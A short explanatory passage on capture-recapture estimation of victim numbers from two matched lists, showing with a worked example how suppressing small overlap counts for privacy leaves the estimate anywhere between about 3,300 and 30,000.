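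An organisation with legal access to both lists could match them and publish only the counts. But statistical agencies often hide small counts to protect privacy, and this method depends on those counts. With lists of 300 and 100 people, an overlap of 9 gives an estimate of about 3,300 victims, while an overlap of 1 gives 30,000. If the organisation published only "fewer than 10", the estimate could be anywhere between those two figures.
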